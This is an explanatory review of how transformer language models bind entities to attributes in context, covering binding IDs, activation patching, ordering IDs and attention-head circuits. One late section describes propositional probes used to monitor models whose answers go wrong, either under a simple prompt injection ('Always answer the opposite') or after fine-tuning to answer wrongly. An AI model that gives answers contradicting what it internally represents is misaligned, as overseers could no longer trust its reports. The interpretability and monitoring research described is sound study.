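# Binding identifiers and role-addressable storage of entities in transformer activations

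## What is the binding problem, and what does it mean to retrieve a value by its role?

Binding is the linking of pieces of information that belong together, such as a person and the country where that person lives. The binding problem is the question of how a brain or an artificial neural network forms such links and keeps them apart when it holds several of the same kind at once. The problem comes from neuroscience, where examples include joining a colour to a shape and following one voice in a crowd. It also arises in language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text and often need a fact that the text has just stated.

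Feng and Steinhardt (2023) illustrate the binding problem in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* with a two-sentence passage in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They asked models which city Bob lives in. If a model retained only a list of the words in the passage, that list would be the same if Alice lived in the capital of Thailand and Bob in the capital of France, but the correct answer would change from Bangkok to Paris. No procedure that uses only the list can therefore answer correctly for both passages.

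A model can learn from its training data that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the passage links Bob to Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt conclude that the link must be in the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each text, and not in its weights, the numbers fixed by training. They call Alice and Bob the entities and the two countries the attributes.

In a second example, general knowledge does not help. The context says that "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and that a map is in Box H, and the model has to continue "Box M contains the". The boxes are the entities and the objects are the attributes. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) used contexts of this form with seven boxes. The format comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), which labelled the boxes with random letters and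 reversed the word order of an older dataset so that the object comes before its box. The question therefore does not repeat the wording of the context, and a model cannot answer by continuing an earlier phrase.

### Roles and fillers

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace a simple form of the binding problem to 1961. Their example is a network with one set of units for colour and another for shape. A red apple and a green pear activate the same units (red, green, apple and pear) as a green apple and a red pear. Adding word vectors causes the same problem. Gallant and Okaywe (2015), in *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences*, note that "The smart girl saw the gray elephant" has the same vector sum as a sentence about a smart elephant and a gray girl.

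One remedy is to store each item with the part it plays. Linguists and computer scientists call the part a role and the item its filler. In "Mary gave the book to John", an example from *Learning to See Analogies* (2020), Mary fills the role of giver and John the role of receiver. Computer scientists also call the role a variable and the filler its value.

A small calculation shows what the role adds. Let the vector for France be (3, 1) and the vector for Thailand (2, 5). Their sum is (5, 6), whoever lives where. Now let "Alice's home" be the role vector (1, 0) and "Bob's home" the role vector (0, 1). Multiply every number in a country's vector by every number in its role vector, which gives a two-by-two grid for each country, and add the two grids:

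| | Alice's home | Bob's home |
|---|---|---|
| first number | 3 | 2 |
| second number | 1 | 5 |

If Alice and Bob trade homes, the columns swap, so the two passages have different grids. Multiplying the grid by (0, 1) returns (2, 5), the vector for Thailand. The calculation needs only the role, so it would return any other country stored under that role. This scheme is called the tensor product representation. Zhang and McCoy (2026) give the general rule in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. The memory is the sum of the products *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ of fillers and roles. Multiplying it by a vector *u*ⱼ recovers filler *f*ⱼ if *u*ⱼ has a dot product of 1 with role *r*ⱼ and 0 with every other role. Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent.

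Zhang and McCoy also fitted representations of this kind to real models, using sentences with one fixed pattern of subject, verb and object. The fit captured more than 90% of the variation in the sentence vectors of three embedding models (models that turn a text into a single vector) and more than 60% in three language models. This is fair evidence that the vectors have role and filler structure, though Zhang and McCoy chose the roles by hand and tested only one sentence pattern.

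However, a language model keeps a separate vector for each word or word fragment in a passage, so France and Thailand never blend the way the apple and the pear do. At the end of the passage, the model has to find the right vector among many.

### Finding an item by place, by content or by role

Retrieval by place finds an item by its location, which is unrelated to the item itself. A cloakroom attendant who receives ticket 14 goes to peg 14 and hands over whatever coat hangs there. Ordinary computer memory works the same way, with an address leading directly to a stored value (Manea, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond*).

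Retrieval by content uses part of the stored material as the cue, as when a few hummed bars bring back the rest of a song. Similarly, a Hopfield network, a computational model of memory, completes a stored pattern from a damaged or partial copy. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, define content addressability by this direct match between the cue and the stored values, and observe that most psychological and neural models of memory have it.

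Retrieving a value by its role means asking for whatever value currently fills that role. A diner who wants to order looks for the waiter, whoever is on shift; *Time-Based Binding as a Solution to and a Limitation for Flexible Cognition* uses the restaurant to illustrate how people bind a role to a person. A variable in a computer program works similarly. After *x* = 2, reading *x* gives 2, and after *x* = 7, it gives 7. Soni and Frank (2025), in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, say that human working memory, which holds a few items in mind for current use, must also be role-addressable. They give the example of recalling an object's colour from its shape.

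Changing the box example shows how the three kinds of cue differ. Suppose a fan replaces the stone in Box M. The cue "what is in Box M" still works and returns the fan, but "something hard and grey" matches nothing. If instead the sentence about the map moves to the front, "the second object mentioned" picks out the coffee, while the cue that names Box M still returns the stone.

The boundary between role and content depends on what counts as the stored item. "Box M" is part of the content if the item is the whole statement that the stone is in Box M, but it names the role if the item is the stone alone. The terms "role" and "content" also don't describe hardware, since a program's variable is usually stored at a numbered address in ordinary memory. A correct answer from a language model therefore doesn't show whether a role or a content cue led to it, and researchers have to examine the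 model's internals to find out.

### How a transformer looks something up

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the effect of one layer as a sum:

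vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, transforms each token's vector separately, while attention moves information between tokens. Each component adds its output to the running vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and every token position has one.

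An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices, which gives every token a query, a key and a value. The query at the current token determines where the head looks, the keys at the current and earlier tokens determine how well each of them matches, and the values are what the head copies. Gershman and colleagues compare this with a book. The index helps a reader find a subject but contains nothing about its meaning, which is in the text on the page. For a query *q* and keys *k*ᵢ of length *d*, the head computes

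score *s*ᵢ = (*q* · *k*ᵢ) / √*d*, and weight *w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

and returns the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

In this example lookup, which uses invented numbers, the model has reached the end of "Box M contains the", and a head there has the query (1, 4, 0, 0). Each vector has four numbers, so √*d* is 2. For simplicity, the head attends only to the three objects.

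| Earlier token | Key | Query · key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.047 | (5, 0, 0, 1) |
| stone | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 8 | 4 | 0.936 | (0, 0, 5, 2) |
| map | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.017 | (0, 5, 0, 3) |

The weighted sum of the values is about (0.23, 0.09, 4.68, 1.97), close to the value of "stone". The head multiplies this sum by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream of the final token, where later layers can turn it into the prediction "stone". The query also overlaps a little with the key of "coffee", but "stone" gets nearly all of the weight because the exponential amplifies its moderately higher score.

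This arithmetic is the same whatever the keys encode. The lookup is by place if the keys reflect a token's position in the text, and by content if they reflect the meaning of "stone". For a lookup by role, the key at "stone" must carry some mark of Box M. Feng and Steinhardt propose that this mark is a vector the model adds to both the entity and its attribute. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) liken keys to the memory addresses in models of the brain, where gates control what enters and leaves each address.

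In these models, a token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the model computes the vectors for "stone" and "Box M" without using the question that follows. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* that this favours storing information in a form that later tokens can find, because the model cannot work out the answer to every possible question in advance.

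### Testing what a model uses

The main experimental tool is activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from a run on another text. Some papers call it an interchange intervention or causal tracing. Feng and Steinhardt's procedure, adapted to the two-person example, goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the target passage (Alice in France, Bob in Thailand) and save the activations.
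2. Run it on a source passage with other names and countries, say Carol in Italy and Dan in Peru, and save those activations as well.
3. Overwrite the target activations at "Thailand" with the source activations at "Peru". Keep the rest of the passage's activations at their original values, so that the change cannot spread through them.
4. Ask where Bob lives, and compare the answer with the one the model gave before the patch.

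If the answer changes from Bangkok to Lima, the overwritten activations carried the country that the model used for Bob. Barez and colleagues define the effect as the normal run's performance score minus the patched run's. A common score is the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for two candidate answers.

Patching at every layer and token shows where information sits at each stage of the computation. Zhang and McCoy did this with a prompt that states that an actor will see a student and then leaves a blank for the person who does the seeing. They patched in activations from a prompt about a linguist and measured how far the answer shifted towards "linguist". Patching shifted the answer at the subject of the sentence in early layers and at the final token in late layers, so the model had moved the information between those positions in the layers between.

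Path patching helps to find the route that information takes through a model. Traylor and colleagues describe it in terms of a sender and a receiver, each of which can be an attention head. The experimenter runs the model on a clean text and on a corrupted one that differs in a single token, then inserts the sender's corrupted output into the clean run. The model recomputes only the activations on the route from sender to receiver, keeps the clean values of those off it, and runs as usual from the receiver onwards. If the prediction now matches the one for the corrupted text, it depends on that connection. An experimenter can also restrict the route to part of a head, such as its keys, to distinguish the effect of a change in the keys from that of a change in the queries.

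An easier method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as which box an object is in, from the activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, because the probe only reads a copy of the activations and doesn't affect the model's computation. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and that a powerful probe can succeed by picking up accidental correlations or noise. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from the real one. Even a probe that passes this check doesn't show whether the model uses the information, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) recommends an intervention to test that. Dai and colleagues found a direction in the activations that tracked the order of the boxes,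 noted that it might have no effect on the answer, and edited the activations along it to find out.

A patch can settle the question because it replaces only the chosen activations, so any change in the answer must come through them. But replacing the whole vector at "Thailand" replaces everything the vector encodes, so a successful patch does not show which part mattered. A failed patch is even weaker evidence, because the model may store the same information elsewhere and use that instead. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that conclusions about which components are important could also depend on how the text was corrupted or the answer scored.

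## Do language models mark an entity and its attribute with a shared vector?

Feng and Steinhardt (2023, presented at ICLR 2024) propose that a language model gives an entity and its attribute a common label, which they call a binding ID. The label does not depend on the words it marks. In the passage about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, the first pair has ID 0 and the second has ID 1. Carol and Italy would also have ID 0 if they came first in another passage.

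The hypothesis has four steps:

1. The model forms a binding ID *k* for each pair.
2. The activations at the entity's token encode the entity and *k*.
3. The activations at the attribute's token encode the attribute and the same *k*.
4. To answer a question about an entity, the model finds the attribute that has the entity's binding ID.

Feng and Steinhardt write Γ_E(e, k) for the activations that encode entity *e* with ID *k*, and Γ_A(a, k) for those that encode attribute *a* with ID *k*. They add that nothing else in these activations affects the answer, so the activations at "Thailand" hold only Thailand and the ID 1, with no usable record of Bob. A model could instead store Bob's name, or something derived from it, along with Thailand. One multiple-choice format did work in a more direct way like this, but it was the exception among their tasks.

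### Replacing and moving activations

We can distinguish these possibilities with the patch described earlier, which replaces the activations at "Thailand" with those at "Peru" from a passage about Dan. If the activations at "Peru" recorded Dan as the resident, no country would match Bob after the patch. If they recorded only Peru and ID 1, the model should place Bob in Lima.

Feng and Steinhardt ran this kind of test on LLaMA-30b, a 2023 Meta model with about 30 billion parameters. Each passage had two names and two countries. When they patched in a new country, the model gave high probability to that country's capital if asked about the person with the same ID, and its answer about the other person stayed the same. After they patched in a new name, the model linked it to the old name's country. When they replaced both a name and its country, the model answered a question about the new name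 with the new country, but gave the candidates roughly equal probabilities when asked about the deleted name. For names, they had to patch both the name token and the next one, because both carried information about the pairing.

However, "Peru" and "Thailand" were each the second country in their passages. A model that matched the second country to the second person by their positions in the text would give the same results. To rule this out, the experimenters had to change a word's apparent position without changing its activations. This is possible in models with rotary position embeddings, where each attention head rotates its queries and keys by an angle proportional to the token's position before multiplying them. Suppose the angle is 10 degrees per token. A query at position 20 turns by 200 degrees and a key at position 12 by 120 degrees, so their score depends on the 80-degree difference,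 which corresponds to a distance of eight tokens. (Real heads combine many rotations at different speeds.) The model applies the rotation separately in every layer and doesn't add it to the residual stream. An experimenter can therefore leave the activations at "France" as they are and rotate their keys as if the word were where "Thailand" is.

Feng and Steinhardt swapped the apparent positions of the two names in small steps, and then did the same with the countries. If the model paired names and countries by position, its answers should have swapped too. The probabilities hardly changed when the names moved, and they drifted slightly and gradually when the countries moved. A country became more probable as it moved later in the text.

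The country became more likely whichever person the question was about, so they treat the drift as a bias towards later text and not as part of the binding. A likely cause is that rotary embeddings tend to reduce attention to distant tokens. The accuracy measure corrects for this bias by subtracting from each country's log probability the median for countries in the same position (first or second) across all questions, before checking which country scores higher.

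This experiment leaves one kind of position information in place. The model computed the activations at "France" while the word was the first country in the passage, and those activations may encode that it came first. Changing the word's apparent position would not erase this information, and later work did find an encoding of this kind, the ordering ID.

### Adding and subtracting the difference

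Both tests treat the activations at a word as a block. To separate the label from the word, Feng and Steinhardt suppose that the model simply adds one to the other:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f_A(a) is the part that represents the attribute and b_A(k) is the binding vector for ID *k*. The formulas for entities work the same way. An entity and its attribute share the ID *k*, but in these formulas their binding vectors can differ.

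Nobody can measure b_A(k) directly, because only the sum is observable. Adding a fixed vector to every f_A(a) and subtracting it from every b_A(k) would leave all the activations unchanged, so the data cannot show where one part ends and the other begins. The difference between two binding vectors does not have this problem:

Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0) = Γ_A(a, 1) − Γ_A(a, 0)

In an example with invented numbers, the binding vector is (1, 0) for the first entity-attribute pair and (0, 2) for the second.

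| | Country's own part | As the first country | As the second country |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (3, 1) | (4, 1) | (3, 3) |
| Thailand | (2, 5) | (3, 5) | (2, 7) |

Subtracting the "first" column from the "second" gives (−1, 2) in both rows, so the difference doesn't depend on the country. In the original passage, France has the vector (4, 1) and Thailand has (2, 7). Adding (−1, 2) to France's vector gives (3, 3), its vector as the second country. Subtracting (−1, 2) from Thailand's vector gives (3, 5), its vector as the first. Together, these changes swap the two countries' labels and leave their own parts unchanged.

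Real activations also vary with the rest of the passage. Feng and Steinhardt therefore estimated each difference from 500 samples with varying names and countries, so that whatever was specific to one word would average out. They then edited LLaMA-30b's activations on passages with two pairs and measured how often its answers matched the original text:

| Question about | No edit | Countries trade labels | Names trade labels | Both trade labels |
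|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy near zero means that the model gave the other person's country almost every time. If the edit had only destroyed the information, the model would have chosen at random between the two countries, with an accuracy of about 0.5. When both the names and the countries trade labels, Alice and France both have ID 1 and the original pairing returns, as it should if the model compares the two labels. Random vectors of the same length had no effect, with accuracy between 0.97 and 1.00 in every condition.

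This is the strongest of the three tests because the words and their positions stay fixed while the answer changes. However, the averaged difference between first and second countries contains everything that regularly distinguishes them, including their order of appearance, and the experiment does not show which part of that difference the model uses.

Editing the labels also affected multi-step reasoning. In a harder task, the question added facts such as "The person living in Paris likes tan" and asked for Elizabeth's favourite colour, which requires going from Elizabeth to France to Paris to tan. LLaMA-65b, a larger model from the same family, correctly answered 73% of the questions about the first person and 79% of those about the second. Accuracy fell to between 24% and 28% after one label swap, about what a complete reversal would produce, and returned to 71% and 77% after a double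 swap.

Feng and Steinhardt also tried statements that link three things, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". In each test, the statements shared one of the three terms, so only the other two differed. For example, Carol and Samuel were both from Italy, and the question asked what Carol from Italy liked. The tests covered all six choices of which term to share, which to name in the question and which to ask for. Accuracy was 1.00 without an edit, at most 0.03 after one swap and at least 0.99 after both swaps. Names, countries and hobbies can therefore each serve as the cue or the answer, and the labels are not tied to people.

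### Which vectors work as labels

If the model had a fixed set of labels, only a few vectors would work as labels. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-13b. They first subtracted the measured difference from the second pair, which gave both pairs the same label and reduced accuracy to chance. They then added a new vector to each pair and checked whether accuracy recovered. The new vectors were combinations of Δ(1) and Δ(2), the differences between the first pair's label and those of the second and third pairs in a three-pair passage.

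Most combinations worked, including vectors between the original labels and vectors well outside them, as long as the two pairs received vectors that were far enough apart. When the vectors were close together, accuracy stayed near 50%. The labels therefore behave like points in a continuous space, where the model can distinguish distant points but confuses nearby ones. Random directions do not work, so this space is only a small part of the activation space. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that certain attention heads compare the labels, since an attention score measures how well two vectors match.

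### Other texts and other models

An abstract label should work outside the kind of text it came from. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels in passages with three names and three countries, then added differences measured on other tasks. Guessing among three candidates gives an accuracy of 0.33.

| Task that supplied the vectors | Typical content | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CAPITALS (the same task) | Alice lives in the capital city of France | 0.88 |
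| PARALLEL | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively | 0.87 |
| FRUITS | A person likes eating a certain food | 0.80 |
| SHAPES | A shape has a certain colour | 0.71 |
| BIOS | A name followed by a short biography | 0.47 |
| Zero vector | none | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | none | 0.31 |

The PARALLEL result is the most informative because its passages put all the names before all the countries within one sentence, so the vectors cannot just mark which sentence a word belongs to. The SHAPES result shows that much of the label stays the same when people and places are replaced with colours and shapes. BIOS is a weak source because its attributes are each about a sentence long, while the method edits single tokens.

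Feng and Steinhardt applied the edits to the LLaMA models and to Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes. They used passages with three pairs and moved each label to the next pair. The edits produced the predicted answers more reliably in larger models, and they report binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of both families.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) supports the effect of size with a different method. It gave Pythia models lists of six pairs followed by distracting text, and trained a probe to read the right attribute from the activations at the end of the question. At the end of training, the probe's accuracy was close to the one in six expected from guessing among the listed attributes in the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, and 0.65 to 0.71 in those with one billion or more. The probe reads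 the result of the lookup and not the label, so these results don't test the additive formula.

Size alone does not explain the difference. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall", using arbitrary tokens and a new pairing every time. A transformer with the GPT-2 Small architecture, which is smaller than the smallest Pythia model in Ravulapalli and Chadha's comparison, switched to the other attribute in 100% of trials when they swapped its binding IDs. The failure of small Pythia models is therefore unlikely to reflect a hard limit on what networks of that size can represent, and may instead be due to their having too many other things to learn.

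The variety of the training data mattered most in Li and Webb's experiments. The swap worked less often when the data were less varied, succeeding in 23% of trials with a vocabulary of only five tokens and in 44% when every token had appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute during training. With narrow data, a network can rely on associations between particular tokens, so an abstract label is less useful.

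Li and Webb also obtained a rate of 100% from a plain multilayer perceptron without attention. Such a network has one hidden vector for the whole sequence and none for individual tokens, so the result suggests that an abstract signal controls the pairing, rather than a label on each word. This is a reason for caution about the swap as a test, because a successful swap is good evidence that the signal doesn't depend on the particular words but weaker evidence of how the network uses it.

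### Short passages and frozen activations

All of Feng and Steinhardt's passages followed templates, and most contained two or three pairs. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, object that much of the evidence on binding comes from very short texts of this kind, with one relation per entity. If a text says that Jose was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin, a label for the person is not enough to distinguish his birthplace from his home, because both cities are linked to Jose.

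One study tested longer passages with several relations per entity in two newer models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The activations at each attribute encoded its entity and the relation linking them along two separate directions. Moving activations along these directions changed the models' answers, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect. This supports the general idea of a small subspace for binding, though with a two-part label instead of Feng and Steinhardt's single one. Another paper, *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on ten binding tasks and found that models also retrieve entities in other ways.

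In their interventions, Feng and Steinhardt also froze the activations at all the words they did not edit, unlike in a normal run. This isolates what each word stores. It also strengthens the evidence that the model does not rely on copies of the pairing stored at later words, because the edits would have failed if it did. But the experiments do not show how the model creates the labels while it reads, or how the labels at later words depend on the earlier ones.

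### Finding the binding subspace

The swaps show that the model matches the vector at "Alice" with the vector at "France", but the averaged differences don't show whether the two are identical, similar or quite different. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt looked for the matching rule in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024; published at ICLR 2025). They assumed that some matrix *H* makes the product b_E(k)ᵀ *H* b_A(k′) large only when *k* and *k*′ are the same.

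They could have estimated *H* from examples of matching words, but it would then have captured only the labels that occurred in those examples. Their method instead measures how the model responds to small changes in any direction:

1. Take a passage with two pairs and move the two names' labels to the midpoint between them, by adding half of Δ_E(1) to the first name and subtracting half from the second. Do the same for the countries. The model can no longer tell the pairs apart, and the average probability of a correct answer falls to 0.5.
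2. Add a vector *x* to the first name and subtract it from the second. Add a vector *y* to the first country and subtract it from the second.
3. Ask about both people and average the probabilities of the correct answers. Call the result F(*x*, *y*).
4. Calculate how F changes as *x* and *y* change together. This is the matrix of second derivatives, ∇ₓ∇ᵧF, which is part of what mathematicians call a Hessian.

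Suppose that F(*x*, *y*) = 0.5 + *x*ᵀ*Hy*, and that each activation has two numbers, but only the first matters for binding. *H* then has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. If *x* = (0.2, 0) and *y* = (0.3, 0), the two changes align and F rises to 0.56. If *y* = (0, 0.3) instead, F stays at 0.5. The second derivative is exactly *H* here, but in a real model it is an approximation. Singular value decomposition then ranks the directions in *H* by strength.

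Feng and colleagues applied the method to Tulu-2-13b, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 with 5,120-dimensional activations. They tested the result on passages with three names and three countries by swapping only the part of two names' activations that lay in the candidate subspace. If that part holds only the label, the model should swap those two people's countries and leave the third person's unchanged.

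The 50 strongest dimensions were enough to switch the pairing in all three possible exchanges, even though the method had used only passages with two pairs and therefore no third label. Random subspaces of any size failed to switch the pairing without also switching the names. A competing method, Distributed Alignment Search, finds a subspace by directly optimising for successful swaps. It was also trained on two pairs, and it worked for the first and second names but failed for the second and third. That comparison is good evidence that the Hessian method picks up structure in the model, and not just the difference between two particular labels.

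Feng and colleagues found that the binding vectors at "Bob" and "Peru" are not quite the same. They hypothesize that the two vectors match at around layer 15 of the model's 40 and then change in later layers. On this account, the model reads the name's vector near layer 15 and the country's near layer 30, after it has changed. Their method for detecting pairs relies on this hypothesis, since it compares all words at layer 15.

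### Reading statements from the activations

With the subspace, Feng and colleagues could work out which words a model has paired without asking it. They scored the match between two tokens *s* and *t* as

d(*Z*ₛ, *Z*ₜ) = *Z*ₛᵀ *U S*² *U*ᵀ *Z*ₜ

where *Z*ₛ and *Z*ₜ are the two tokens' activations at layer 15, *U* contains the 50 directions and *S* their strengths. In words, the formula keeps only the part of each vector that lies in the binding subspace, gives more weight to the stronger directions and takes a dot product.

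Feng and colleagues combined this binding score with four simple probes that detect names, countries, foods and occupations. Each probe compares a token's activations with the average activations for each of its possible values, such as "Peru" or "nurse", and outputs the best match or nothing. For every country, food or occupation detected, the program picks the name with the highest score and outputs a statement such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). They call the whole system a propositional probe.

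They built it from template sentences about two people, each with a country, a food and an occupation. They then tested it on the same facts rewritten as short stories by GPT-3.5-turbo, and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked Tulu-2-13b about each fact directly. The table gives the share of passages with all six facts right and, in brackets, the average overlap, which is the number of facts in both the output and the correct list divided by the number in at least one of them.

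| Text | Propositional probe | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.97 (0.99) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| English story | 0.55 (0.90) | 0.93 (0.98) |
| Spanish story | 0.26 (0.78) | 0.40 (0.78) |
| Template, told to answer the opposite | 0.98 (0.99) | 0.07 (0.49) |
| English story, told to answer the opposite | 0.55 (0.90) | 0.04 (0.48) |
| Spanish story, told to answer the opposite | 0.24 (0.76) | 0.06 (0.51) |
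| Spanish story, model trained to answer wrongly | 0.09 (0.68) | 0.00 (0.00) |

In the first three rows, the probe recovers most facts but often misses at least one. Some of these errors are unrelated to binding. For example, the food probe found the correct set of foods in only 58% of the Spanish stories. When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding subspace with a random one, the overlap on template sentences fell from 0.99 to 0.33. Finding all six attributes but assigning three of them to the wrong person would give the same overlap of 0.33, so the probe was using the binding subspace to match attributes to people.

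The other rows cover two cases in which the model's answers were mostly wrong. In three of the rows, the text began with the instruction "Always answer the opposite", a simple version of a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text. In the last, Feng and colleagues had fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish text incorrectly. The probe still did about as well as before under the instruction and only moderately worse after the fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues also tested passages that gave people's occupations and genders, some of which went against stereotypes. The probe was less biased than the model's answers but still biased, which suggests that stereotypes affect both how the model pairs words and how it then answers.

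Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often represent a text faithfully even when their answers do not, and that such probes could help to monitor them. The first conclusion fits the data for the settings they tested, but where the answers go wrong is less clear. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that a probe's success on wrong answers does not show that the model's output has lost the information. In their counterexample, a model chooses between answers A and B. It always scores A at 0, and scores B at −1 when B is correct and −2 when it is not. The model therefore always answers A, and a probe of its activations could be right every time that answer is wrong. But the correct answer can also be read from B's score, so the information did reach the output.

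On 193 wrong answers from a fully trained Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, a decoder that used the final activations did no better than one that used only the scores of the candidate answers. The sample was small and the uncertainty wide, so the result doesn't rule out a modest loss of information at the output.

In passages with three people, the probe's binding score did not clearly separate the second person from the third, although swaps in the same subspace worked. Feng and colleagues suspect that some of the subspace's 50 dimensions are unrelated to binding and add noise.

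Feng and colleagues also varied how the text presents the facts. Long phrases between a name and its country made no difference, and neither did most changes of order. Accuracy fell when the text named Alice and Bob together and then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former", reversing the order of the countries relative to the names. The probe paired both people correctly in 44% of these passages, compared with 25% expected from assigning each country at random and 0% from pairing strictly by order of mention. In 78% of the failures, the probe assigned both countries to the same person, and requiring a different country for each person raised its accuracy to 76%. The researchers infer that the subspace reflects both the true pairing and the order of mention.

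## What does the shared vector encode, and how is a value looked up with it?

The binding vector could encode anything that distinguishes one pair from the others. The simplest candidate is whether the pair comes first, second, or third. Dai and colleagues tested this on the box task by looking for a direction in the activations that tracks the order in which a text mentions its boxes. They call this signal an ordering ID.

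### A direction that tracks order of mention

Dai and colleagues worked mainly with Llama2-7B and with texts that list seven objects in seven boxes. They collected activations from 1,000 samples at the box's letter in the question, such as "Z" in "Box Z contains the". They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, and very clearly at layer 8, the activations lined up along one direction in the order the text mentioned the boxes, from the first to the seventh, whatever letters the boxes had.

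To test whether this direction affects the answer, the researchers took questions about the first box and moved the activation at its letter along the direction in equal steps. These are the results for one text:

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object that many places after the first | coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

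The question was always about Box Z, which held the coffee, but the answer moved down the list about one object per step, except that the model gave "map" twice and then skipped the coat. According to Dai and colleagues, such errors occur because each place in the order covers a range of values along the direction, so a step of fixed size sometimes stays within one range and sometimes jumps over the next.

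The pattern also held on average. With each step, the raw score of the original object fell. The score of every other object rose, peaked when the number of steps roughly matched its place in the list, then fell. Texts about people who sell, move or push things gave similar results, as did tests on Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Float-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic.

Dai and colleagues narrowed down what Feng and Steinhardt had found with averaged differences. They changed a much smaller part of the activation, and the answer still moved to the object they chose, so order of mention is enough to redirect the lookup in lists like these. However, they edited the activation for the box named in the question, whereas Feng and Steinhardt changed the labels on words in the passage. Dai and colleagues did not examine how the model encodes order in the passage itself.

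It is less clear whether the ordering ID and the binding ID are the same thing. In a list with one object per box, the third object is always in the third box, so the two indices always match. Dai and colleagues tried texts that mention the same words without linking them, such as "the bell and Box F are scattered around". The direction still tracked the order of both objects and boxes, and the correlation between the two was only slightly weaker than in the normal texts. The model evidently records order whether or not the text links the words. A lookup can use this order to label pairs when the objects and boxes come in the same order. Order alone would give the wrong answer in the passages with "the latter" and "the former", where Feng and colleagues found traces of both order and true pairing.

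A single direction also has limited capacity. In a 2025 version of the study, Dai and colleagues put three objects in one box and mentioned them first, third and sixth. They needed more than 20 dimensions to predict all three positions from that box's activation.

### Why order of mention differs from token position

Feng and Steinhardt found that the answers hardly changed when they swapped the token positions that attention heads use for two names or two countries. The label could still be based on order, because the swap left the ordering ID in the residual stream intact.

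Dai and colleagues separated order from token position in three further tests. They first put filler of varying length in front of the list, from "OK" to "There is no particular reason". This shifts every later token but leaves the order unchanged. The activation's value along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with filler length.

Next, they repeated a fixed statement, such as one about a PC in Box Z, so that boxes with different places in the order appeared at the same token position. The activations still lined up by the order of the boxes.

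The last test added a long run of "ah, ah" after the first object and box. With the edited question, one step along the direction still led to the second object. If a step meant "a few tokens further on", it would have led into the run of "ah, ah" instead. This test is the most informative of the three because it involves the model's answer and not just a correlation.

These tests show that the model produces something like a count of items, which it can use later wherever the items are in the text, but they don't show how it works out that a box is the third one.

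### Four groups of heads in the box task

A label is only useful if some part of the model compares it with others. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* traced this part of the computation in Llama-7B with path patching. The researchers first found the heads with the largest direct effect on the prediction, then the heads that affected those, and so on. They identified 72 heads in four groups, counting a head once for each group it belongs to. The table lists the groups in the order information passes through them.

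| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Readers | 5 | The box's letter in the list | Gather information from the statement about that box |
| Position Detectors | 20 | The box's letter in the question | Read the earlier mention and pick up the position of the right object |
| Position Transmitters | 7 | The final token | Copy that position from the question's letter |
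| Value Fetchers | 40 | The final token | Use the position to find the object, and copy it |

The first three groups are linked through values, so each one copies what the previous group wrote. The last link is through queries, so the information from the Position Transmitters determines where the Value Fetchers attend. The object moves directly from its own token to the final token, without passing through the box's letter.

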